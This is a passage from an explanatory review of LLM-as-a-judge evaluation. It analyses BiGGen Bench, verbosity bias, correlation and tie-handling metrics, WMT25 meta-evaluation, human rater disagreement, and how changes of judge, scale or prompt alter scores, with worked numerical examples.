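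*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines which parts of the BiGGen Bench prompt matter, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. The judges agreed closely with people only when the prompt included both the reference answer and the descriptions of the scores. Averaging several sampled scores worked better than taking one answer at temperature zero, which supports the averaging in G-Eval. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning helped little when the criteria were already detailed. This may partly explain why written analysis helped so much in Chiang and Lee's experiments, where the criteria were much less specific.

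### Does the judge prefer longer answers?

Judge models often favour long responses, a tendency called verbosity bias. Kim and colleagues compared response length with GPT-4-Turbo's scores, reported a correlation of 0.05 and an *R*² of 0.049, and concluded that their results were free of this bias.

These two figures can't both be right. In a regression with one explanatory variable, *R*² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.05 gives an *R*² of 0.0025. An *R*² of 0.049 would require a correlation of about 0.22, which is modest but not negligible.

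With 78,795 judgments, the reported *p*-value of 2.69 × 10⁻⁴² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.049. A correlation of 0.22 would give a *p*-value hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller. The paper therefore seems to have printed the correlation as *R*². The true *R*² is about 0.0024, which means that length and score share only about a quarter of one percent of their variation. The regression line predicts an average of 352 tokens for responses that score 1 and 402 for those that score 5.

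The number of judgments also looks slightly too high. It equals 103 × 765, as if every model had answered every prompt, but the base models did not answer the multilingual ones. AIMS's *BiGGen-Bench*, a page in a Stanford database of test results, lists 76,555 judgments. The difference of 2,240 equals 32 base models times 70 multilingual prompts. Using the lower number barely changes the correlation.

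The correlation is tiny, but this doesn't prove that the judge is unbiased. Verbosity bias means that a response gets a higher score than it deserves because it is long. Suppose weak models tend to ramble, making long responses worse than average, and the judge gives extra credit for length. The two effects could cancel out and leave almost no correlation. Pooling all the prompts can also hide a bias, because a good poem may be shorter than a good travel plan.

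A better test would be to lengthen responses without improving them and score them again. Another would be to check, using the existing data, whether the judge's scores exceed the human ratings by more on long responses than on short ones. The researchers credit the detailed rubrics and direct scoring for the small effect of length, but they didn't test other formats because of the cost.

### One reference among many good answers

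Because the judge may favour responses that resemble the reference answer, some later users of the benchmark have changed the prompt. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tells the judge that the reference only illustrates the top of the scale, and that a valid alternative shouldn't lose points merely for different wording. It also reserves a 5 for responses with no notable flaw. The instruction about the reference may keep a paraphrase from losing points, but it wouldn't help the third solution to the problem about 560, which conflicts with the rubric itself.

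*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) leaves out the reference. The judge returns only a number in one version of the prompt and writes feedback first in another. Omitting the reference removes the risk of copying it, but also removes information that *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* found necessary for close agreement with people. The risk and the benefit can both be real, because a reference can improve the scores of most responses while lowering those of a few unusual good ones.

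The score attached to the reference answer could also matter. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests this by adding references that deserve scores from 1 to 4. One model writes them, and another checks that they match the rubric's descriptions. The paper also varies the order in which the rubric lists the scores. In a preliminary check on BiGGen Bench and FLASK data, each judge scored with the usual reference three times and took the majority vote. GPT-4.1's scores correlated best with human scores.

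### Letting a model write the criteria

Writing and checking 765 rubrics by hand takes a lot of work, and a user with new prompts has to write new rubrics. *WritingBench*, a benchmark covering six areas of writing and 100 narrower fields, instead has a language model generate the criteria for each request. A separate model, trained for the purpose, then scores the text against them. The criteria can cover style, format and length, so a short formal letter can be judged by different standards from a long story.

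This approach is much easier to extend than BiGGen Bench, but it adds another source of error. If the model that writes the criteria misunderstands what the request needs, the judge may apply the wrong criterion even if it makes no mistakes itself. Using a different model to write the criteria can also change the scores, even with the same judge and text. BiGGen Bench avoids this variation by keeping its rubrics fixed.

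*WritingBench* reports that training data selected with its method enabled a 7-billion-parameter model to write better than GPT-4o. This shows that the scores can help select training data. It is weaker evidence that the criteria match what readers want, because a model trained on texts that one judge scores highly will tend to score well with similar judges.

### Can BiGGen Bench still separate the best models?

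The benchmark separated models from 2024 well when they differed widely in ability. The scores GPT-4-Turbo gave, averaged over the eight capabilities other than multilingual tasks, were 1.13 for phi-1, a small base model, 3.69 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.22 for GPT-4-1106. Across the 42 models that both had tested, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.909 with the LMSys Arena, where people vote between the answers of two chatbots.

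The separate capability scores also show differences that the average hides. Llama 2 70B Chat averaged 3.67, almost the same as GPT-3.5-turbo, but scored higher on safety (4.38 against 3.88) and lower on reasoning (3.22 against 3.65). Both gaps are roughly twice their standard error, so they are probably real. Kim and colleagues suspect that safety training made the Llama 2 models less capable at other tasks.

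The best models were much harder to tell apart. The top five, Claude 3 Opus and four versions of GPT-4, averaged between 4.10 and 4.22. Each average covers about 665 prompts, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.06, so the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly 0.06, or somewhat less because both answer the same prompts. The gap between first and fifth place is therefore of borderline statistical significance, and the gaps between adjacent places, at most 0.05, are too small to rely on.

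The human ratings can't settle such close comparisons. The four models that people rated on most prompts averaged between 2.7 and 3.7, well below the top group, and three of them were within 0.1 of each other. A judge that recognises a poor answer from Llama 2 may not distinguish between two very good ones.

Lee reports an average of 4.189 for EXAONE 3.5, which LG released in December 2024. This would match the second-best model from the original test, but Lee doesn't name the judge, so the two scores may not be comparable. AIMS lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning models have not yet reached its ceiling. That label is based on the original 103 models, and models have improved a lot since then.

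Newer models may also have been trained on the test, because its prompts, rubrics and full-mark reference answers are all public. A high score from a 2026 model could therefore reflect ability, memorization or both. Developers who want to compare current models would do better to write new prompts and rubrics in the same format, keep them private and have people rate some of the responses from the strongest models.

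## How agreement with human raters is calculated and what limits it

The headline results for the four instruments each measure agreement with people differently.

| Instrument | Headline figure | What the figure compares | Result for random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-DA with GPT-4, no reference | Pairwise accuracy of 87.6% | The order of two translation systems | About 50% |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | Spearman's correlation of 0.514 | The order of 16 summaries of one article | About 0 |
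| FActScore, best procedure for each response model | Error below 2 percentage points | Two average scores for one response model | Errors of 7.5 to 21.5 points |
| BiGGen Bench with GPT-4-Turbo | Pearson's correlation of 0.623 | Scores for single responses | About 0 |

Converting the figures to a common scale doesn't make them comparable, because agreement also depends on whether it is measured on whole systems or single segments. If there are no ties, Kendall's correlation is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so GEMBA's 87.6% accuracy on whole translation systems becomes 0.75, well above G-Eval's 0.514. On single segments, the same GEMBA scores had Kendall correlations of only 0.31 to 0.41.

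### Five texts, many results

The choice of measure matters even when the scores stay the same. Suppose a human and a judge model each rate five texts:

| Text | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation uses the difference between each score and that rater's average, which is 3 for the human and 3.2 for the judge. Multiplying the two differences for each text and adding the products gives 7. The squared differences add up to 10 for the human and 6.8 for the judge, so the correlation is 7 / √(10 × 6.8), or about 0.85.

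Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Texts A and B tie in the judge's order, so each gets rank 1.5, and the correlation is 8.5 / √(10 × 9.5), or 0.87.

Kendall's correlation looks at the ten possible pairs. The judge orders eight of them as the human does, reverses D and E, and ties A and B. The result depends on what happens to the tie:

| Treatment of the tied pair | Calculation | Kendall's correlation |
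|---|---|---|
| Count it as an error | (8 − 2) / 10 | 0.60 |
| Give it no credit or penalty, but keep it in the total | (8 − 1) / 10 | 0.70 |
| Adjust the total for ties (tau-b) | (8 − 1) / √(10 × 9) | 0.74 |
| Leave it out completely | (8 − 1) / 9 | 0.78 |

If a paper reports only "Kendall's correlation", the figure could be any of these. Pairwise accuracy is also ambiguous, since it is 80% if the tie counts as an error and 89% if the tie is excluded.

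The two averages differ by only 0.2 points, and FActScore reports this kind of difference as its main error figure. The difference would still be 0.2 if the judge had given the five texts 4, 5, 3, 2 and 2, but Pearson's correlation would then be −0.85.

One extreme score can also change Pearson's correlation a great deal. If the judge had a longer scale and gave text D a 20 instead of a 5, Pearson's correlation would fall from 0.85 to 0.45, while Spearman's and Kendall's would not change. GEMBA-MQM can produce such jumps because one critical error subtracts 25 points. Like Kocmi and Federmann, Lavie and colleagues object to this sensitivity and to the assumption of a linear relation, so they prefer rank-based measures. However, plain rank-based measures ignore the size of the differences between scores.

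### Averaging, pooling and range

Averaging scores across many translations can make a judge that is unreliable on single translations look excellent at comparing systems. Suppose the true quality of single translations has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 20. The correlation between its scores and the true quality is then 10 / √(10² + 20²), or 0.45. If each system's score is an average over 400 translations, the standard deviation of the random error falls to 20 / √400, or 1 point. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation at the system level is 3 / √(3² + 1²), or 0.95.

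Averaging reduces only random errors. If the judge scores every translation from one system three points too high, perhaps because of the system's style, that system's average is also three points too high.

Pooling outputs from different prompts can raise a correlation too. In this invented example, three systems translate an easy sentence and a hard one:

| | Easy: system 1 | Easy: system 2 | Easy: system 3 | Hard: system 1 | Hard: system 2 | Hard: system 3 |
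|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 90 | 92 | 94 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| Judge score | 93 | 92 | 91 | 53 | 52 | 51 |

For each sentence, the judge ranks the systems in the reverse of the human raters' order, so both correlations are −1. But Pearson's correlation over all six scores is 0.99, because the judge, like the human raters, gives lower scores on the hard sentence.

Whether pooling is a mistake depends on the purpose. A pooled correlation is relevant to an editor looking for the weakest passages in a document, who needs a judge that can compare different sentences. Someone choosing between translations of the same sentence needs the correlation within each sentence. G-Eval's 0.514 is an average of correlations within articles, while BiGGen Bench's correlations cover responses to many prompts, so differences between prompts may have raised them.

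The range of quality among the systems also affects measured agreement. Suppose human raters give five good systems averages of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and the judge gives them 82, 80, 84, 81 and 83. The table shows how agreement changes after adding one terrible system that both score at 20.

| Measure | Five good systems | With the terrible system |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.30 | 0.998 |
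| Spearman's correlation | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 73% |

The judge is no better at comparing the good systems than it was before. A developer choosing between two strong models should therefore look for a test restricted to strong models, even though its correlation will probably be lower.

The choice of texts has a similar effect. To save effort, the WMT25 organisers had people rate only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. This makes differences between systems easier to find, but the results may not apply to texts that all systems translate similarly.

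### Giving credit for correct ties

Two translations can be equally good, and a judge should get credit for recognising this. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count three possible verdicts for each pair: the first translation is better, the second is better, or they tie. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the automatic verdict matches the human one:

*accuracy = (pairs in the correct order + correctly predicted ties) / all pairs*

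This creates a problem for measures that return decimals, which almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Tie calibration solves it by treating any difference up to some threshold as a tie, using the threshold that gives the measure its highest accuracy against the human ratings.

Take four translations of one sentence:

| Translation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 100 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
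| Trained measure | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Judge model | 95 | 95 | 95 | 80 |

The trained measure orders five of the six pairs correctly but gives A and B different scores when they should tie, so its accuracy is 83%. With a tie threshold of 0.02, it gets all six right. The judge model correctly ties A and B and orders three other pairs correctly, but it wrongly ties C with both A and B, so its accuracy is 67%. Calibration can't improve this, because a threshold can only add ties.

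Deutsch and colleagues also recommend calculating precision and recall separately for ties and for correct orderings. In the example, one of the judge's three ties is right, so its precision on ties is 33%, while its recall is 100%. The judge orders the other three pairs correctly, but people saw a difference in five pairs, so its recall for correct orderings is 60%. Its orderings are therefore reliable, but it often gives a tie where people saw a difference.

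WMT calculates calibrated accuracy separately for the translations of each source text and then averages the results. This removes the pooling effect and allows measures with very different scales to be compared. It probably also explains some of the poor segment-level results of judge models at WMT25. Their scores tend to cluster on a few round numbers, while most of that year's human raters used a slider from 0 to 100, so the human scores contain fewer ties.

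Calibration can hide differences between measures, as the results for Egyptian Arabic show. The organisers prompted twelve general-purpose judge models, and nine of them had the same segment-level accuracy, 0.369. At the system level, the same nine ranged from 0.171 to 0.587. Probably, people had tied 36.9% of the pairs, and each of the nine judges did best with a threshold so high that every pair counted as a tie. An accuracy of 0.369 would then mean that a judge's scores for single translations were of no use, which is hard to tell from the number alone.

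The threshold also depends on human ratings of the test set. Someone who applies the measure to new translations has no such ratings and must guess which differences are too small to matter.

### Taking certainty into account

Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy in 2024 to replace ordinary pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it compares the degree of certainty that one is better based on the human ratings with the degree of certainty based on the automatic scores.

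It measures certainty with a *p*-value for the claim that system A is better than system B. A value near 0 is strong evidence for A, a value near 1 is strong evidence for B, and 0.5 favours neither. Each pair earns

*credit = 1 − |human p-value − automatic p-value|*

and the final score is the average credit over all pairs. The table gives four invented cases.

| Human *p*-value | Automatic *p*-value | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
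|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.63 |

In the second row, the measure reverses the human order of two systems, but it loses very little credit because people found them nearly equal. In the third row, it matches the human order but with far too much confidence, so it gets only partial credit.

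The finer scoring of soft pairwise accuracy makes it easier to tell measures apart. On the WMT25 data, Lavie and colleagues sorted the measures into 20 significance groups with soft pairwise accuracy but only 10 with ordinary pairwise accuracy, although the averages hardly changed.

Soft pairwise accuracy has some drawbacks. Its *p*-values come from repeatedly resampling segments and averaging their scores, but averaging segment scores isn't the correct way to calculate a system's score for measures such as BLEU and chrF. The *p*-values also depend on the number of segments. With more segments, small differences become significant and soft pairwise accuracy moves closer to ordinary pairwise accuracy, so results from test sets of different sizes are not strictly comparable.

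The organisers form significance groups by going down the list and starting a new group at the first measure that differs significantly from any measure already in the current one. As a result, two neighbouring measures can end up in different groups even if the test finds no significant difference between them.

### Scoring translations without the source

A good result in a meta-evaluation means little if a metric can get it without doing the task. WMT25 therefore included two sentinel metrics, which lack information needed to judge a translation properly. SENTINEL-SRC predicts the quality of a translation from the source text alone, and SENTINEL-CAND predicts it from the translation alone.

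SENTINEL-SRC would do well if the organisers pooled all segments, because difficult texts tend to get worse translations. But it can't tell which of two translations of the same text is better, so it did poorly, as expected, when translations were compared only within each source text. Its average was 0.193 for segments, lower than all but one other measure, and 0.509 for systems, about the level of guessing.

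SENTINEL-CAND did not see the source, yet its segment-level average was 0.494, slightly above those of all twelve general-purpose judge models, which did. The best of them, GPT-4.1, had 0.489. Lavie and colleagues nevertheless write that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should.

Part of the reason may be that SENTINEL-CAND gives decimal scores, which avoids the ties that lowered the judge models' accuracy. Bad translations are also often clumsy or garbled, which a reader can notice without the source. At the system level, SENTINEL-CAND averaged 0.572, and 0.684 after the organisers removed translation systems that developers had probably tuned on automatic measures. GPT-4.1 reached 0.840 on the reduced set, so access to the source clearly helped there.

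A test set of ordinary system outputs may contain few fluent translations with the wrong meaning, so a measure that ignores meaning can still agree fairly well with human raters. In tests on specially built examples contributed to WMT25, automatic measures gave overly high scores to text that was fluent but irrelevant to the source.

### When human raters disagree

Human ratings contain errors and differences of opinion, so even a perfect judge would not agree with them completely. Suppose each rating is the true quality plus an independent random error, and the correlation between two raters is 0.50. A perfect judge's correlation with either rater would be √0.50, or 0.71. Its correlation with the average of their ratings would be higher, at 0.82, because averaging cancels some of the errors.

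Agreement between two people is therefore not a strict upper limit. In this example, a judge with a correlation of 0.60 would agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does, and still be well short of perfect. The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. If raters share a bias, such as a dislike of informal language, a judge with the same bias can exceed the calculated limit.

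WMT25 has two human ratings of each translation for 14 of its 16 language pairs. The overall error rates were close, at 33.6% in the first set and 32.5% in the second. But the annotators often marked different passages, and the average F1 score between them was only 47.5%.

The organisers used only the first set of ratings for their main results because the second arrived too late for a full analysis. They used the second set to test how well another rater could identify translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The table compares the second rater's F1 scores with those of two judge models for translations from English.

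| Target language | Second human rater | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 39% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 19% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 15% |

People were clearly better than the judge models for the first three languages, where many systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script. For the other three, the judge models did about as well as the second rater or slightly better. Two people rarely agreed on which Russian translations were terrible, partly because there were so few, so this result doesn't mean the models are good at finding them.

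Ignoring human disagreement can lead to the wrong conclusion about a measure. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested whether translation measures still work on unfamiliar subjects. They collected 18,800 human annotations of translations by the same six systems in three language pairs, covering news and two technical fields. Within each language pair, the same annotators rated all three subjects, so a change of raters couldn't explain the results.

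At first the measures appeared robust on the technical texts, with agreement with human raters of up to 0.69 on single segments. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between annotators. On chemistry texts, the measures reached 0.78 to 0.83, while humans reached 0.96. Averaging several annotations raised agreement between humans by up to 0.11. Schmidt and colleagues recommend always reporting agreement between annotators alongside a measure's agreement with them.

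Changing the rating task may also make people more consistent. For the 2026 competition, WMT planned to show annotators three systems' translations at once, with the surrounding document, so that they can notice when one translation omits something the others include. A judge model that is given one translation at a time can't make this comparison, so it could agree less with these ratings even if the ratings are better.

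### When can a judge replace an annotator?

Researchers can't decide from a correlation whether to replace human annotators with a judge model. In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test for making this decision. It requires at least three people to rate the same sample of texts.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each text, the judge model or the omitted annotator wins by being closer to the remaining annotators, and both win if they are equally close. The judge beats that annotator if its share of wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance. The allowance is included because a judge model is cheaper and faster, so it can be worth using even if it is slightly worse. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

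Suppose that, on 100 texts, the judge and an omitted annotator are equally close on 52, the judge is closer on 23 and the annotator on 25. Ties count as wins for both, so the judge wins 75% of the time and the annotator 77%. The judge beats this annotator with an allowance of 20 percentage points, which Calderon and colleagues suggest when the annotators are experts (*p* is about 0.005), but not with 10 points, their suggestion for crowd workers (*p* is about 0.13). The result depends heavily on how much quality the researcher is willing to give up.

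The test also depends on how carefully the annotators rate. A judge can more easily replace careless annotators, because they agree poorly with their colleagues. A judge that passes resembles the group about as closely as its members do, but passing is only weak evidence that the group is right.

Some texts have more than one reasonable rating. A blunt but accurate reply might deserve a 3 or a 4 for helpfulness, depending on how someone reads the criterion. If raters must pick one number, the majority's choice is treated as correct, and a judge model that gives the other rating can be marked wrong even though the raters would have accepted it.

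Luke Guerdan and colleagues studied this problem in 2025, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. They proposed letting raters mark every score they consider reasonable, then comparing judges' scores with those sets. Judges chosen using the usual single ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method. Collecting such sets takes more work, but a sample may be enough to show how common the ambiguity is.

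### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are an extreme case, because nobody knows which ideas will succeed and experts disagree strongly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig et al. estimate that human experts would agree with those labels on 77%.

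The 77% applies only to carefully selected pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, four to a proposal. The researchers first rated the proposals alone, then each discussed the ratings with one other researcher and revised them. To measure how consistent the preferences were, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of the two researchers from the other discussion.

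| Ratings used | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |

Discussion increased agreement with outsiders only for ratings in which the researchers had strong confidence, and there were just 65 such comparisons. The benchmark also requires the proposals to differ by at least two points, which raised agreement further. If the researchers had kept every pair, the experts would have done little better than guessing.

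The estimate of human agreement is also indirect. Often no single researcher outside the discussion had rated both proposals in a pair, so the estimate draws a score for each proposal from these outside researchers and compares the two scores. It covers 85 pairs and excludes ties. Baig and colleagues think it slightly underestimates human agreement because people use the scale differently.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely above chance. The pairs also overlap because they are drawn from only 50 proposals, so the result is less certain than it would be with 92 independent pairs. All the other frontier models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

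Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computation, which suggests that a quick verdict understates its ability. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model couldn't search the web.

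Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

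## Why scores from different judging protocols cannot be compared directly

Two judging protocols can each agree well with human raters and still produce scores that cannot be meaningfully compared, because the protocols may measure different qualities, use different scales or make different errors. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for the errors, but they cannot convert a score for grammar into a score for accuracy.

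### One biography, three qualities

Suppose a prompt asks for a short biography of Marie Curie that explains what she won her two Nobel Prizes for. A response model writes: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist who was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891, studied at the Sorbonne and married the physicist Pierre Curie, with whom she had two daughters. She died in 1936." The text reads well, but it gets the year of her death wrong (she died in 1934) and doesn't mention the prizes.

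A G-Eval prompt for fluency covers only the language. If a judge model gave the biography a 3 with 90% probability and a 2 with 10%, on a scale from 1 to 3, the weighted score would be 2.9. FActScore would split the biography into about ten facts, of which Wikipedia supports nine, for a score of 90%. A BiGGen-style rubric could measure whether the response explains both prizes, with a 1 for mentioning neither, a 3 for explaining one and a 5 for explaining both. The biography would get a 1 because it mentions neither prize.

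The table adds two revised versions. One corrects the year of death. The other keeps the wrong year but adds four more true facts by stating that Curie won the 1903 physics prize for research on radiation and the 1911 chemistry prize for discovering radium and polonium.

| Version | Fluency (1 to 3) | FActScore | Rubric on the prizes (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.9 | 90% | 1 |
| Year corrected | 2.9 | 100% | 1 |
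| Prizes explained, year still wrong | 2.9 | 93% | 5 |

FActScore ranks the version with the corrected year first, while the rubric ranks the one that explains the prizes first. Neither ranking is a mistake, so a more accurate judge model wouldn't make them agree.

Even two rubrics with the same scale can give the same text different scores. FLASK's factuality rubric, which Kim and colleagues reprint, gives a 3 to text that is generally accurate but has minor errors or omissions. The original biography would probably get a 3 on this rubric, but it gets a 1 on the rubric about the prizes.

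### Why stretching the scales to 100 doesn't help

Converting scores to a scale from 0 to 100 gives different results depending on the method. Dividing a 4 out of 5 by 5 and multiplying by 100 gives 80, while setting the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 100 gives 100 × (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 75. The gap is wider for a score of 1, which becomes either 20 or 0. The second method doesn't work for GEMBA-MQM, because it has no lowest possible score.

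Converting scores with the same formula doesn't make them comparable. GPT-4's most common score with GEMBA-DA, which rates translations from 0 to 100, was 95. The best of the 103 models on BiGGen Bench averaged 4.22 out of 5 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, which converts to about 84 or 81 out of 100, depending on the formula. With either formula, the best model on BiGGen Bench would look worse than a translation that received the most common GEMBA-DA score.

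Judge models also use the same scale differently. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares scores from 1 to 10 for solutions to research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while the Qwen3 models, especially the largest, mostly gave scores near 10. A 9 could therefore be excellent from one judge and below average from another.

Another option is to express each score as how many standard deviations it is above or below the average, as Ryan and colleagues do in AutoMetrics before they combine measures. The result depends on the other texts in the set, so an average text gets 0 whether the set is strong or weak. AutoMetrics then fits the standardised measures to human feedback, which gives them a shared meaning, but only for the task the feedback covers.

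*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge model gives consistent scores when only the scale changes. Six models scored the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The study converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls if one set of scores is consistently higher than the other.

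Agreement was high on fairly clear-cut tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It was much lower on the summaries in SummEval and the chatbot answers in MT-Bench, particularly for weaker judges. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement may be random variation that would also appear if a judge scored the same text twice on the same scale.

Li and colleagues also had 12 graduate students rate 150 items on all three scales. Over all tasks, the models agreed most closely with the students on the 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale.

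Finer scales matched human ratings more closely in a larger comparison. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) combined ten judge models, four scales and three prompts, and compared the scores with human ratings of how positive or toxic a sentence was. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the average error per sentence was 0.44 points for the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.55 points for the scales from 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, while the longer prompts in this comparison showed only whole numbers for the two coarser scales.

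Scoring toxicity on a scale from −3 (harmless) to 3 made judges overrate it by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges treated 0 as "neutral", which would make it seem the right score for a harmless sentence. In the most extreme case, changing only the scale moved a judge's average error by 0.93 points, although most effects were far smaller.

### When only the judge changes

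The appendix of the BiGGen Bench paper lists the scores that five judges gave the same response models, using the same prompts and rubrics. The table averages these scores for six of the models, giving equal weight to the eight capabilities other than multilingual tasks. Yi-34B-Chat is an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

| Response model | GPT-4-1106 as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Prometheus 2 as judge | Prometheus 2, further trained, as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
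|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.05 | 4.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.06 | 4.10 | 4.19 | 3.95 | 4.12 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 3.87 | 4.01 | 4.17 | 3.90 | 4.03 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 3.60 | 3.70 | 4.21 | 3.54 | 3.90 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.86 | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat | 2.59 | 2.74 | 3.32 | 2.61 | 2.77 |

All five judges put GPT-4-1106, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B in the same order. Yi-34B-Chat's rank varies much more. Prometheus 2 ranks it fourth among all 103 models, above Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, while GPT-4-Turbo ranks it 22nd. Two judges score it below GPT-3.5-turbo.

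Prometheus 2 gives higher scores than GPT-4-Turbo, but subtracting a constant wouldn't make their scores comparable because the gap varies by the model being scored. It is only 0.04 points for GPT-4-1106, but 0.51 for Yi-34B-Chat and almost 0.6 for the small Qwen model. Prometheus 2 also had the lowest correlation with human ratings of the judges for which Kim and colleagues report one, so its score for Yi-34B-Chat is probably too high, although nobody rated that model's answers by hand for the paper.

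Comparing scores from different judges can hide a difference that both judges agree on. Claude 3 Opus gives Yi-34B-Chat 3.90, and the further trained Prometheus 2 gives Llama 3 70B the same score, but both judges rate Llama 3 70B higher than Yi-34B-Chat.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The decimals in the published scores suggest that the two Prometheus judges scored only 58 refinement prompts, while the others scored 76. The difference doesn't explain Yi-34B-Chat's rise, because Prometheus 2 still scores it above Llama 3 70B without the refinement prompts (4.19 against 4.17).

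*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that three different models came first on MT-Bench, depending on which of five judges scored them. On MindEval, four of the five judges produced the same ranking. The paper suggests that MindEval's more specific rubrics may leave judges less room to reward a familiar style.

*TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, fits that explanation. Judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic used the same rubrics and prompt and ranked 11 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.96 and 0.97. Detailed rubrics don't guarantee such agreement, though, since BiGGen Bench has one for every prompt. Rank correlations also don't measure differences between the three judges' average scores.

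Pass rates from yes-or-no verdicts also cannot be compared directly across judges, even when the judges are equally accurate. Suppose two judges each get 24 of 600 verdicts wrong. One wrongly accepts 20 answers and wrongly rejects 4, so its pass rate is 2.7 percentage points too high. The other does the reverse, so its pass rate is 2.7 points too low. Both are 96% accurate, but their pass rates on the same answers differ by 5.3 points.

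Such differences in leniency are common. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models judge answers to 600 very hard exam questions, with the correct answers in the prompt. The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5%, but the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting wrong answers changed by up to 56.1 percentage points when they switched models. The 96.5% may be too high, because they took the majority verdict as correct for the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, so an error that nearly all judges made would have counted as correct.

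To measure the effect of changing judges, researchers also need to know how much one judge varies between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) keeps 500 prompts and their responses fixed and varies only the judge set-up. It also reruns the default judge, GPT-4.1, to measure how often verdicts change when the set-up stays the same. The paper had used a model name that didn't specify a version, so some of these differences may be due to changes to the model between May and August.

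### When the prompt changes

Rewording a prompt doesn't shift all judges' scores in the same direction. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine ways of prompting four open judge models in 27 languages and collected more than a million scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the scored texts were human-written references, so large differences between scores mainly reflect the judging protocol.

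Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points but lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. Averaging over the judges would hide most of this effect. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompting method 1.2%, and the interaction between the two another 5.6%. A correction for a prompt's effect, estimated with one judge, may therefore be wrong for another.

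Gemma's large increase may have come mostly from the translation removing a problem specific to the plain English prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues used that prompt as the baseline, and Gemma scored unusually low with it on several tasks. With the other prompts, Gemma's scores were similar to those of the other judges.

Some judges are much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, rankings from the GPT-OSS judges under different prompts correlated at about 0.95 or higher. Each solution's score was an average over 64 calls, which removes most of the random variation that a user making one call would see.

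### Scoring alone or side by side

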